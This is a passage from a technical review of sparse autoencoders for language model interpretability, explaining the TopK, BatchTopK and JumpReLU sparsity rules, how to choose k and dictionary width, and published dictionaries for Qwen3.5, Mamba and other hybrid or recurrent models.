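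An ordinary TopK SAE trained on the output of one of the same model's attention layers, also with 2,048 features and $k = 32$, had far fewer dead features. Young could classify 1,875 of them, which leaves at most 173 dead. On Mamba-2's state with $k = 64$, no atoms were dead, and only three were dead on gated linear attention (GLA), a related layer that also lacks the delta rule's overwriting step. DeltaNet had 1,604 dead atoms at the same $k$. Young attributes the difference to the shape of the writes. The missing overwriting step is another possible cause, but the preprint doesn't test it.

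## TopK: fixing the number of active features

Most of the SAEs described so far use TopK to choose their active features, including the Qwen team's dictionaries for Qwen3.5 and many of Young's dictionaries for recurrent states. Almost all the evidence about the rule itself comes from Transformers or synthetic data, and few experiments test whether it suits recurrent models equally well.

### The rule and its gradient

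For each token, TopK compares the pre-activations of all the features:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} z_{pre,i} & \text{if } z_{pre,i} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take an invented example with an activation of three numbers, $x = (2.2,\ 1.0,\ 1.0)$, a dictionary of six features, $k = 2$ and a bias $b$ of zero. Suppose the encoder produces the pre-activations

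$$z_{pre} = (2.0,\ -0.5,\ 0.3,\ 1.5,\ 0.9,\ -1.2)$$

The two largest belong to features 1 and 4, so the code is $(2.0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0)$. If feature 1 has the decoder direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and feature 4 has $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = 2.0\,(1, 0, 0) + 1.5\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0,\ 0.9,\ 1.2)$$

The remaining error is $e = x - \hat{x} = (0.2,\ 0.1,\ -0.2)$, and the squared error is 0.09.

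The gradient of the squared error with respect to the value of an active feature is $-2\,d_i \cdot e$, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. For feature 1 the gradient is $-0.4$, so training raises the feature's value on inputs like this one. For feature 4 it is $+0.2$, so training lowers the value. These gradients propagate back to rows 1 and 4 of the encoder. Columns 1 and 4 of the decoder receive the gradient $-2 z_i e$, so training moves both columns towards the error $e$. The bias $b$ also receives a gradient.

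Features 2, 3, 5 and 6 get no gradient from this token, in the encoder or the decoder. A plain ReLU would have let feature 5 fire, since its pre-activation was 0.9, but under TopK it gets no gradient even if its direction exactly matches the remaining error. The selection step has no gradient because a tiny change in the weights normally leaves the same features on top. A feature therefore learns only from tokens on which it is already among the $k$ largest, which is one way for features to die.

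The optional ReLU before the selection matters only when fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive. If only one of the six pre-activations had been positive, plain TopK with $k = 2$ would also have kept the least negative of the others, and the reconstruction would have subtracted a little of that feature's direction, whereas with the ReLU only one feature would have fired. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the ReLU version with $k = 64$ and describes it as keeping "at most k positive entries".

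### The penalty that TopK replaced

The L1 penalty that Cunningham and colleagues used also weakens the features that should stay on, and the size of this effect is easy to derive for a single feature. Suppose the feature's direction has length 1, the input contains that direction with strength $a$, and no other feature overlaps with it. The SAE chooses a value $f \geq 0$ to minimize

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

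Setting the derivative $-2(a - f) + \lambda$ to zero gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the loss is lowest at $f = 2.6$, although the correct value is 3. The penalty subtracts the same 0.4 from every active feature, so a feature of strength 1 loses 40% of its value and a feature weaker than 0.4 becomes zero. Researchers call this shrinkage. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code but also shrinks the remaining features more. TopK needs no penalty, so the loss is $(a - f)^2$ and the best value is $f = a$.

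The ReLU causes a related distortion. Because of superposition, a feature's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its concept is absent. An SAE with a ReLU can remove these false activations by lowering the feature's bias, which sets a threshold $t$, but this also subtracts $t$ from the values that remain. With $t = 1$, a strength of 3 becomes 2. Multiplying by 1.5 restores the 3, but a strength of 2 then becomes 1.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies this double role of the threshold as the core problem with ReLU SAEs. TopK avoids the problem by using the pre-activations to choose which features fire and leaving the selected values unchanged.

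### The case for TopK in 2024

Gao and colleagues took TopK from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. To test whether shrinkage occurs in practice, they trained SAEs with each rule, froze the decoder and the choice of active features, and then searched for the feature values that best reconstructed each input. For ReLU SAEs, the best values were larger on average than the encoder's, as the derivation predicts. For TopK SAEs, the best values were closer to the encoder's and differed in no consistent direction. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between ReLU and TopK, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain why TopK did better.

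The second advantage is that TopK sets the sparsity directly through $k$, whereas with an L1 penalty one has to try several values of $\lambda$ to reach a desired L0. Setting $k$ directly also makes it easier to compare SAEs of different widths at the same sparsity.

TopK also gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. On GPT-2 small with 32,768 features, TopK had a lower error than ReLU at the same L0 and was about level with Gated SAEs, which use separate encoder computations to decide whether a feature fires and how strongly. The advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary width. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model, TopK improved the model's predictions by more than its lower error suggested. Simple token patterns also described TopK features better, capturing more than 1.5 times as much of each feature's activity at similar precision.

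TopK soon lost its lead over the other alternatives to ReLU. A month later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared it with JumpReLU on the Transformer Gemma 2 9B in *Jumping Ahead*, and found that JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's and often slightly better.

### One budget for every token

TopK uses the same number of features for a token that contains almost no information as for one in the middle of a dense technical sentence. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their method and wrote that the constraint should ideally apply to the average number of active features instead.

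The competition for $k$ places also makes a feature's activity harder to interpret. In the example above, a feature with a pre-activation of 0.9 did not fire, but on a simpler token 0.9 might be the second-largest value, and the feature would fire. A feature can therefore be inactive because its concept is absent or because other features were stronger.

A TopK SAE also adapts to the $k$ it trained with. When Gao and colleagues varied $k$ after training, the error kept falling until $k$ was slightly above its training value, then became much worse. Adding a second loss computed with $4k$ active features prevented this. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to every $k$ up to 128. Its method, HierarchicalTopK, sorts the active features by strength, computes the reconstruction error after adding each one,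 and averages these errors. On Gemma-2 2B, one such SAE matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at $k = 32$, 64 and 128. It also had fewer almost inactive features than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs when $k$ was lowered after training.

### Sharing the budget: BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the limit from the token to the batch. For a batch of $B$ tokens, BatchTopK pools all the pre-activations and keeps the $B \times k$ largest. Suppose that $k = 2$ and that a batch holds two tokens with these pre-activations:

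| | Pre-activations | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Token 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 1 |

Both rules keep four values, but BatchTopK drops the 0.5 and keeps the 3, which matters far more to the reconstruction.

Under this rule, a token's code depends on the other tokens in its batch, which makes no sense when the goal is to find which features are active in a particular sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a single threshold $\theta$ for all features, so a feature fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$, regardless of the other features. They set $\theta$ by taking the smallest positive value that survived in each of a number of batches and averaging these values. The switch has little effect on reconstruction accuracy. When Balagansky and colleagues evaluated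 a BatchTopK SAE with a threshold instead of a fixed number of features per token, variance explained rose by 0.0013. The same change lowered it from 0.858 to 0.851 for a plain TopK SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with $k$ at 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. The number of active features under BatchTopK ranged from one to more than 80 per token. Very low counts clustered on the start-of-text token, where the activation contains little information. They did not test whether the features were easier to interpret.

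BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch, and longer activation vectors generally produce larger pre-activations. A few extremely long vectors could therefore use up much of the batch's budget of active features. Filtering out such vectors, as the Qwen team did, or scaling every vector to the same length, as Gao and colleagues did, would presumably matter more with BatchTopK than with TopK.

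### A threshold for each feature: JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} z_{pre,i} & \text{if } z_{pre,i} > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Values above the threshold stay unchanged, so the threshold causes no shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalize the number of active features directly instead of using an L1 penalty. Their loss is $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda L_0$, where $L_0$ is the number of features active on one token.

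The difficulty is training the thresholds. On any given token, moving $\theta_i$ slightly almost never changes which features fire, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because some tokens lie right at the threshold. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,E[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = (I_i - \lambda)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the feature's pre-activation falls at the threshold, and $I_i$ is the rate at which squared error rises when the feature stops firing on those tokens. Each activation removed by raising the threshold lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ but increases the squared error by $I_i$. The threshold settles where the two are equal, so each feature fires only when firing reduces the error by at least $\lambda$. During training, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this derivative from the pre-activations within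 a narrow window around the threshold.

| Rule | Active features per token | Control over sparsity | Rule on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | varies | indirect, through $\lambda$ | any positive value |
| TopK | at most $k$ | direct | $k$ largest values |
| BatchTopK | varies | direct, as an average | one shared threshold |
| JumpReLU | varies | indirect, through $\lambda$ | one threshold per feature |

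JumpReLU gives up direct control over sparsity. Adding a loss that penalizes the distance from a target L0 helps, but the trained SAE can still miss the target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with such a loss while adding noise to the pre-activations. With a target of 256 active features, the two noisiest settings ended at 122 and 203, and another setting overshot by 30%. TopK and BatchTopK avoid this problem because they set the number of active features directly.

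BatchTopK and JumpReLU otherwise perform similarly. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error, but JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less except at the sparsest setting. *SynthSAEBench* found them nearly identical on synthetic data at 20 and 25 active features per token. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces the fixed budget with sparsemax, which sets the number of active features based on the input.

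### Choosing k

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values of $k$ are incorrect, and that setting $k$ too low harms every feature. Researchers had long treated the choice as a matter of preference, with lower values giving simpler codes and higher ones better reconstructions.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and B is present on half of the tokens where A is. With $k = 1$, only the feature for A fires on these tokens. If its direction is exactly A, the squared error is 0 when B is absent and 1 when B is present, or 0.5 on average. If the SAE instead adds half of B to the feature, the squared error is 0.25 on every token. Training therefore pushes the feature toward the mixed direction, which adds some B to the reconstruction even when B is absent. If B tends to be absent when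 A is present, the feature picks up a negative amount of B instead.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how the limit on active features affects what an SAE learns, using synthetic data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. BatchTopK SAEs trained with a limit of 11 recovered the features exactly. With a limit of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88, so the usual measure favored the wrong dictionary. They also proved that when the limit is below the true count, gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if training starts there. With a limit of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many remained correct. Starting at 20 and lowering the limit to 11 during training still recovered the true features, whereas starting at 2 and raising it did not, which is a good reason to start with a high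 limit.

For language models, where nobody knows the true count, they propose measuring how much the decoder directions overlap:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Mixed features share components, so their directions are more similar and $c_{dec}$ rises. In SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{dec}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 of about 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks that use only a few features at a time. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including some for large models. The evidence that such values can be too low is fairly strong, but the evidence for where the best value lies is weaker. The $c_{dec}$ curve for Gemma-2-2B was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

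Other measures favour a smaller $k$. Balagansky and colleagues automatically scored features by whether a language model could recognize, from a short description, the texts on which a feature fires. On Gemma-2 2B, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower when trained with $k = 128$ than with $k = 32$, while HierarchicalTopK scored nearly the same at both. Gao and colleagues had found a similar disagreement between measures on GPT-2 small, where a larger $k$ made features harder to describe with token patterns but better at matching known concepts. But concept matching got worse at $k = 512$, close to the 768 dimensions of the activation.

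These findings are compatible because a small $k$ removes a feature's weak activations, which are often the ones that fit its description worst. The feature then becomes easier to describe even if its direction is a mixture of concepts. *SynthSAEBench* shows the trade-off in data with known features. As L0 rises, features fire in more of the cases where their concept is present, but also more often when it is absent. The data had 34 active features on average, yet an L0 of 25 worked well for most of the SAEs. Those SAEs had 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, so the true number of active features may not be the right target when a dictionary is too narrow to hold all the concepts. Dictionaries for real models will usually be too narrow as well.

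### Features that fire all the time

Some features fire on a large share of tokens, and each one uses a place in the budget of $k$ active features whenever it fires. If 20 features each fire on half of all tokens, they take 10 places per token on average, which is a fifth of the budget at $k = 50$ and a twentieth at $k = 200$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and that these features tend to be less interpretable. However, they make up less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU dictionary with 131,000 features.

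These dense features reflect something in the residual stream and are not just a product of the sparsity rule. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that dense features represented from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. Hardly any dense features appeared in it. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

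Many dense features come in pairs with opposite directions, because feature values are never negative and the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some track the position in a sentence or how uncertain the model's next prediction is. One pair reconstructs most of the direction along which activations vary most, and it remained when Sun and colleagues changed L0 or the dictionary width. They could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Changing $k$ is therefore unlikely to remove dense features, although a larger $k$ lets more other features be active alongside them.

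### Whether recurrent models need a different rule

Recurrent layers might need a larger $k$ than attention layers to explain the same share of variance. The softmax in an attention layer suppresses weak matches. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers have no softmax, so each read returns a little of every stored value whose key isn't perpendicular to the query. The layer's output may then contain many small contributions, and a TopK SAE would leave most of them in its reconstruction error.

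The state also changes slowly when the decay is close to 1, so consecutive tokens should mostly share the same features, but TopK selects features for each token separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows mathematically that TopK and BatchTopK amount to assuming that the codes for different tokens are independent. That assumption is doubtful for any model that processes text, and more so for a state that carries over from token to token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives features their own timescales, though it still uses BatchTopK to select features at each token.

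These arguments are untested. No published experiment appears to vary $k$, or compare TopK with BatchTopK or JumpReLU, on the residual stream of Mamba, RWKV or a hybrid model. *Qwen-Scope* offers the same two values of $k$ for the attention-only Qwen3 models and the hybrid Qwen3.5 models, which shows that the same setting can work for both, but not that it is best for either. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained its SAE for Mamba-130M with an L1 penalty and used an existing SAE of a different width for Pythia-70M, so its results can't separate the effect of the sparsity rule from that of the architecture.

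Measurements of the raw activations weakly suggest that the two kinds of model are similar. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) divided activations into subspaces and used the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to estimate what share of them were sparse. That share fell from 60% in the early layers of Mamba to 15% in the late ones, and from 55% to 15% in GPT-2. It is a different quantity from L0, so it doesn't give a value for $k$. The same paper found Mamba much more sensitive to small disturbances, with an average gradient sensitivity of 76 against 18 for GPT-2, although the spread was wide (a standard deviation of 54 for Mamba). If that holds generally, the same reconstruction error could do more damage in Mamba, and one should choose $k$ by running the model on the reconstructions as well as by variance explained.

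The little direct evidence on the recurrent state does not favour a particular sparsity rule. In Young's experiments on Gated DeltaNet, neither a larger $k$ nor JumpReLU produced a dictionary that was both sparse and mostly alive.

Qwen3.5 contains both recurrent and attention layers, so it would be a good model for properly testing whether recurrent layers need more active features for the same quality. One could train SAEs with several values of $k$ on the outputs of neighbouring layers of each kind and compare them. Until someone does this, the safest course for a new recurrent model is to train at several values of $k$, including some well above 100, and discard those where $c_{dec}$ has risen steeply. Computing $c_{dec}$ requires only the decoder directions, so it applies to any architecture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider it most useful where labelled tests don't exist, such as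 for models of biology and chemistry.

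## Expansion factor: how wide the dictionary is

The width $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary, of which each token may use at most $k$. The expansion factor, $n/d$, is the ratio of the width to the activation's dimension $d$. A dictionary of 32,768 features for vectors of 2,048 numbers has an expansion factor of 16. Cunningham and colleagues treated this ratio as a hyperparameter, $R$, and set the width to $n = R\,d$.

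Most SAEs have many more features than their input has dimensions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this an overcomplete dictionary. Because of superposition, a dictionary with one entry per dimension would be too small to list a layer's concepts. But nobody knows how many concepts a layer stores, so no particular width follows from theory.

### Lower error and finer features

A wider dictionary usually reconstructs better at the same $k$ because its features can match each activation more closely. For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions represents "January" as $(1, 0.5)$ and "June" as $(1, -0.5)$. The months share the first coordinate and differ in the second. With $k = 1$ and a single feature for both words, the best direction is $(1, 0)$, and the squared error is 0.25 for each word. With two features, each can point at one word and the error is zero, but the dictionary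 no longer has a feature for months in general.

The gains on real models are smaller. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports reconstruction errors for TopK SAEs on layer 12 of the Transformer Gemma-2-2B. At $k = 20$, the error was 3.11 with 4,096 features, 2.63 with 16,384 and 2.35 with 65,536. Doubling $k$ to 40 at the smallest width lowered the error to 2.50, a larger reduction than quadrupling the width gave.

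Wider dictionaries also did better on most of the other tests that Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small. One test measured how well the best single feature could solve each of 61 labelled classification tasks. Finer features are harder to describe correctly, though. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "fires on the word stop" is too broad, but it scores highly under an automatic method that mostly checks whether a description covers the cases where the feature fires. They warn that this problem grows as dictionaries get wider and features become more specific.

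### The 2024 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues also measured how the error depends on width for GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 family, all of them Transformers. One can give every width the same amount of computation, or train each until its loss stops improving. They called the first comparison "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because people want the features and not the reconstructions, and a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily. For GPT-4 SAEs trained to convergence, they fitted the normalized error as

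$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

For a fixed $k$, the first term is a power of $n$ with exponent $-0.017 - 0.042 \ln k$, or about $-0.16$ at $k = 32$ and $-0.22$ at $k = 128$. Extra width therefore helps more when more features can fire. The second term doesn't depend on $n$.

At $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of 0.47 for 32,768 features, 0.42 for 131,072 and 0.36 for about a million. Keeping 32,768 features and raising $k$ to 128 gives 0.39. A fourfold increase in $k$ therefore reduces the error more than a fourfold increase in width, as on Gemma-2-2B.

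In the formula, the second term sets a floor of about 0.20 at $k = 32$ for any width. There can't be a true floor, because an infinitely wide dictionary could list every possible activation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations contain other structure, and perhaps noise, which a dictionary captures extremely slowly as it grows. The formula holds only for $k$ well below $d$.

Larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same $k$, and their error fell more slowly with width. If this holds for hybrid models, an expansion factor that works on a small model may be too low on a large one.

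### Rarer features and more computation

A TopK SAE with $n$ features activates $k$ of them per token, so the average feature fires on a fraction $k/n$ of tokens. At $k = 50$, it fires once every 655 tokens with 32,768 features and once every 1,638 with 81,920. Features that fire on a large share of tokens take up some of the $k$ places, so a typical feature fires even less often.

A TopK feature learns from the reconstruction error only when it fires, so wider dictionaries need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grew with dictionary width $n$ roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Because the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of features, each feature gets fewer examples. At the GPT-4 rate, the average feature in a dictionary 100 times as wide gets about a fifth as many ($100^{-0.35} \approx 0.2$).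 They note that the trend must break at some width, as the examples per feature would otherwise fall towards zero.

For each token, the encoder multiplies the activation by an $n \times d$ matrix, so the computation per token is proportional to $n$. The number of training tokens grows as $n^{0.65}$, so total computation grows as about $n^{1.65}$, and a dictionary 16 times as wide takes nearly 100 times as much computation to train. Wider dictionaries also need a lower learning rate, because the largest one that still converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

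Some of the features added by a wider dictionary may never become useful. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead, or more than a million. Width also affects how many features are dead at initialization, particularly when the activations have a large mean.

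### Feature splitting and absorption

In the invented example of the months, one feature in the narrow dictionary became two in the wide one, which researchers call feature splitting. A dictionary doesn't give a unique list of a model's concepts, because the level of detail depends on the chosen width. A narrow SAE may have a single feature for months while a wide one has twelve, one for each month, and both can be accurate.

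The limit of $k$ active features encourages feature splitting. A dictionary could represent "January" with a general feature for months plus a feature for what is special about January, but that would use two of the $k$ active features. A single January feature that includes what months have in common uses only one, which leaves room for a feature that represents something else in the sentence.

A related problem, called feature absorption, appears when the wide dictionary keeps its general feature. If the January feature already includes what all months have in common, the general month feature adds nothing on the word "January" and stays off. It then looks like a feature for months but has an exception that its description doesn't suggest. Absorption matters most to people who want to use one feature as a detector.

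Matryoshka training is the usual remedy, because the smallest nested portion of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If that portion doesn't include the January feature, the general feature for months has to fire on "January" too. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes how Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs for the Gemma 3 Transformers, adds this loss to JumpReLU.

Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that wider dictionaries were generally better on nearly every measure they used, but none of those measures tested directly for absorption. Low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that the features are right, as later comparisons on Gemma and on synthetic data showed. Matryoshka training makes the choice of width less final, since one dictionary contains several narrower ones that work on their own.

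### Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope*, which the Qwen team published in May 2026, is the largest set of dictionaries for hybrid language models described here. It also includes dictionaries trained with the same method on ordinary Transformers. Of the seven models it covers, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B use only attention, while Qwen3.5-2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B are hybrids. The two A3B models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks.

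The Qwen team trained a separate TopK SAE on the residual stream after every layer, using text from Alibaba's in-house pretraining data. The report doesn't give the number of tokens. The loss included an auxiliary term, with a weight of 1/32, to reduce the number of dead features. All the SAEs use base models except those for Qwen3.5-27B, which use the instruction-tuned version. The model cards say that it is mostly reasonable to apply an SAE from a base model to its post-trained version.

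The five models that don't use a mixture of experts all have an expansion factor of 16, with a choice of $k = 50$ or 100. The width therefore grows from 32,768 features for vectors of 2,048 numbers to 81,920 for vectors of 5,120. If the finding that larger models need wider dictionaries carries over, Qwen3.5-27B should have a higher error than Qwen3.5-2B at the same $k$. The two mixture-of-experts models have one set with 32,768 features and $k = 50$ and another with 131,072 features and $k = 100$. Width and $k$ both change between these sets, so comparing them can't show the effect of width alone.

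The example code on the *Qwen-Scope* card for Qwen3.5-2B computes the pre-activations as $W_{enc}x + b_{enc}$, without subtracting the decoder's bias from $x$. The two forms are equally general, because the subtraction only shifts each feature's pre-activation by a constant, which $b_{enc}$ can include. But other software may subtract the bias automatically, which would give wrong feature activations with these weights.

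### Transformers and hybrids under one recipe

The release contains three pairs of models that are nearly matched, which would make it a good basis for comparing the two architectures:

| Attention only | Hybrid | Dimensions $d$ | Features $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 28 layers | Qwen3.5-2B, 24 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | Qwen3.5-9B, 32 layers | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 48 layers | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 40 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 and 131,072 |

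The report doesn't give the variance explained or the loss recovered for any SAE. The only information on their quality is that "almost all" had a negligible number of dead features by the end of training, with no counts or definition of a dead feature. The report therefore doesn't show whether the hybrids were harder to decompose.

The only difference the paper reports between the models is that extremely long activation vectors were most common in two of the Transformers. It doesn't report this for the third, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so architecture alone doesn't explain the pattern. Model size or training data could also matter.

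The report also doesn't compare Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers. Six of the 24 SAEs for Qwen3.5-2B come directly after an attention layer, but comparing them with the rest would reveal little about layer type. Neighbouring SAEs receive nearly the same residual vector, even if one follows a recurrent layer and the other an attention layer. Isolating the layer types would require SAEs trained on what each layer adds to the residual stream, which this release doesn't include.

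The evidence that the features are useful also comes mainly from Transformers. The Qwen team picked a few features that fired more often on toxic text than on clean text, and labelled a new text toxic if any of them fired. On English text, the best layer reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The team also found that suppressing a feature for Chinese stopped a Qwen3 model from mixing Chinese into an English answer. The experiments on safety data and reinforcement learning used Qwen3 models too. None of the results that name a model are for Qwen3.5, so the claim that its features work equally well is based on the shared recipe.

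### Weights for Qwen3.5-27B

Qwen3.5-27B has activations of 5,120 numbers, so an expansion factor of 16 gives each dictionary $5{,}120 \times 16 = 81{,}920$ features. The encoder and decoder each have $81{,}920 \times 5{,}120$ weights, or about 419 million, so one SAE has about 839 million. The SAEs for all 64 layers have about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the language model. The release has one set for $k = 50$ and another for $k = 100$, which together have about 107 billion weights and take up 215 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

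The ratio of SAE weights to model weights is similar for the smaller hybrids, about 1.6 for Qwen3.5-2B and 1.9 for Qwen3.5-9B. An SAE with an expansion factor of 16 has $32d^2$ weights per layer, while these models have roughly $16d^2$ to $20d^2$. At this expansion factor, the SAEs therefore have about twice as many weights as the model, whatever the model's size.

Running the SAEs takes fewer multiplications per token than they have parameters, because the decoder uses only the columns of the $k$ active features. The encoder still has to compute every pre-activation, so reading the features at all 64 layers takes about 27 billion multiplications per token, roughly as many as the model itself needs.

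*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to reduce the storage. Each decoder direction may have nonzero entries only at a small, fixed set of positions, and the encoder reuses the decoder's weights. If each direction kept a tenth of its entries, an autoencoder for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B would need about 42 million weights instead of 839 million. The main experiment used Pythia-70M with 4,096 features and only 200,000 training tokens, and the other models tested were also Transformers. It is unknown whether such restricted directions can describe a large hybrid model.

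### Dictionaries for state-space and hybrid language models

Besides the Qwen team, a few academic groups and individuals have trained dictionaries on these models. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues trained one for Mamba-130M because they found no robust public SAE for its middle layers. The Pythia dictionary in their comparison has an expansion factor of 64. In *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026), Kroonen AI decomposed the output of one feed-forward network. Hugging Face user caiovicentino1 published *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* (2026).

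| Model | Activation | $d$ | $n$ | $n/d$ | Sparsity rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | Residual stream, layer 12 | 768 | 12,288 | 16 | L1 penalty | Nagaraj and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Recurrent state, one head | 16,384 | 2,048 | 1/8 | TopK or BatchTopK, 32 | Young |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Residual stream, all 24 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 | 16 | TopK, 50 or 100 | *Qwen-Scope* |
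| Qwen3.5-4B | Residual stream, layer 18 | 2,560 | 40,960 | 16 | TopK, 128 | *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Residual stream, all 32 layers | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 | TopK, 50 or 100 | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Feed-forward output, layer 16 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4 | ReLU with L1 | Kroonen AI |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Residual stream, all 64 layers | 5,120 | 81,920 | 16 | TopK, 50 or 100 | *Qwen-Scope* |
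| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Residual stream, all 40 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 | 16 | TopK, 50 | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Residual stream, all 40 layers | 2,048 | 131,072 | 64 | TopK, 100 | *Qwen-Scope* |

Wang and colleagues' dictionary for Mamba-130M has an expansion factor of 32. Another community release for the same model, in amantimalsina's *mamba-sae*, does not list its width or sparsity rule.

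An expansion factor of 16 is the convention, but no published experiment appears to show that it is the right value for recurrent models. Testing this would require training several SAEs on the same activations with the same $k$ and different widths.

The dictionary for Qwen3.5-4B has the most complete published figures of any in the table. It was trained on 200 million tokens of educational web text, an average of about 625,000 activations per feature. By the end, all but ten of its 40,960 features were alive. Only 24,956 fired on prompts containing code and reasoning, but the others may still be useful, since a small sample of unusual text will miss many features that fire elsewhere.

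The card reports 87% of the variance explained on the training text and 86.6% on the new prompts. The second figure is probably too high, because the card's code divides the error by the variance of all the numbers in a prompt around one overall average, while the standard definition uses a separate average for each dimension. When dimensions have different averages, as they usually do, this makes the denominator larger and the score higher. The code also uses only five short prompts. According to the card, a billion training tokens would raise the score to between 92% and 94%, partly because a similar SAE for the Transformer Gemma 4 E4B reached 93.9% with that many. But the two SAEs also differ in width and in the model they decompose.

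Kroonen AI trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on about 50 million tokens and reports that none of them are dead. The card doesn't include an L0, so it's unclear whether this is because training went well or because many of the features fire on almost every token.

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* uses a narrower dictionary on a large model, with 40,960 features for vectors of 5,120 numbers (an expansion factor of 8) and $k = 50$. Each of its 64 SAEs trained on 110 million tokens about programming and left 6% to 23% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The activations were probably easier to reconstruct than those from general text because the subject was narrow. It is unclear from the card whether Qwen3.8 is a hybrid.

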